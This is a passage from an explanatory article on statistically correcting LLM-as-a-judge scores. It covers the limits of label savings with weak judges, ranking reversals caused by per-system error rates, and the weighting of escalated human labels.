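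Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the system they grade. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This is because the system's failures are no more common than the judge's own mistakes, which makes a "fail" verdict weak evidence of a failure. For a system with 90% good outputs and a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the number of labels needed falls by a factor of 1.64. If the judge has 95% on both, the condition no longer holds and the factor rises to 2.5.

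The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It need not apply when grading is easier than the task itself, such as when the judge has a reference answer. It also assumes that the method uses only verdicts and labels, not the content of the outputs. In experiments on the knowledge test MMLU and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

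### When a correction reverses a ranking

A judge's error rates can differ from one system to another. Suppose 70% of system X's outputs and 65% of system Y's are good. The judge has a specificity of 80% on both, but its sensitivity is 90% on Y and 75% on X, perhaps because X's outputs are terser.

| | System X | System Y | X's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |
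| Observed pass rate | 58.5% | 65.5% | −7.0 |
| Corrected with Y's error rates for both | 55.0% | 65.0% | −10.0 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |

The judge puts the systems in the wrong order, and the shared correction makes this worse because it divides the false gap by 0.7.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same reversal on real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions, on which Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

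| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave −21.8 with shared error rates. Only PPI++ gave the correct order, but it overestimated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

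Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference between systems, and the confidence interval for that difference. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but the correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, for example, the differences in J were not statistically significant and the two models were almost equally accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

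A weak judge can reverse a whole ranking when it grades by its own answers. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks those extra right answers wrong, and it marks the systems' wrong answers right because it makes the same mistakes. A therefore scores 90 and B scores 85, although A actually got 90 right and B got 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others.

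The safest remedy is to label a random sample of each system's outputs and correct each score separately. For two systems, that takes twice as many labels as a shared correction. If error rates also differ between kinds of output, such as short and long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into a statistical model and can let them vary between groups.

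### Using the same labels for both purposes

Labels from escalated cases can't be used to correct a score without weighting, because those cases are harder than average. Suppose a judge is confident about 800 of 1,000 outputs. People grade the other 200 and find 90 good ones. They also check a random 80 of the 800 and find 60 good ones. Each of the 80 represents ten outputs, so the estimate should be (90 + 60 × 10) / 1,000, or 69%. Pooling the labels without this weighting would give 150 good outputs out of 280, or 54%. The random check also shows how often the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong, which can't be learned from the escalated cases alone.

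The same weighting lets a judge decide which cases get more human labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies this to software updates, where an evaluator wants to know whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. Outputs on which both versions agree can't change the difference between them, so they need no labels. Where the versions disagree, the judge can direct more labels to cases that look suspicious. The result stays valid even if the judge is bad and wastes labels, as long as every one of these cases keeps some minimum chance of selection and the choice comes before anyone sees the label.
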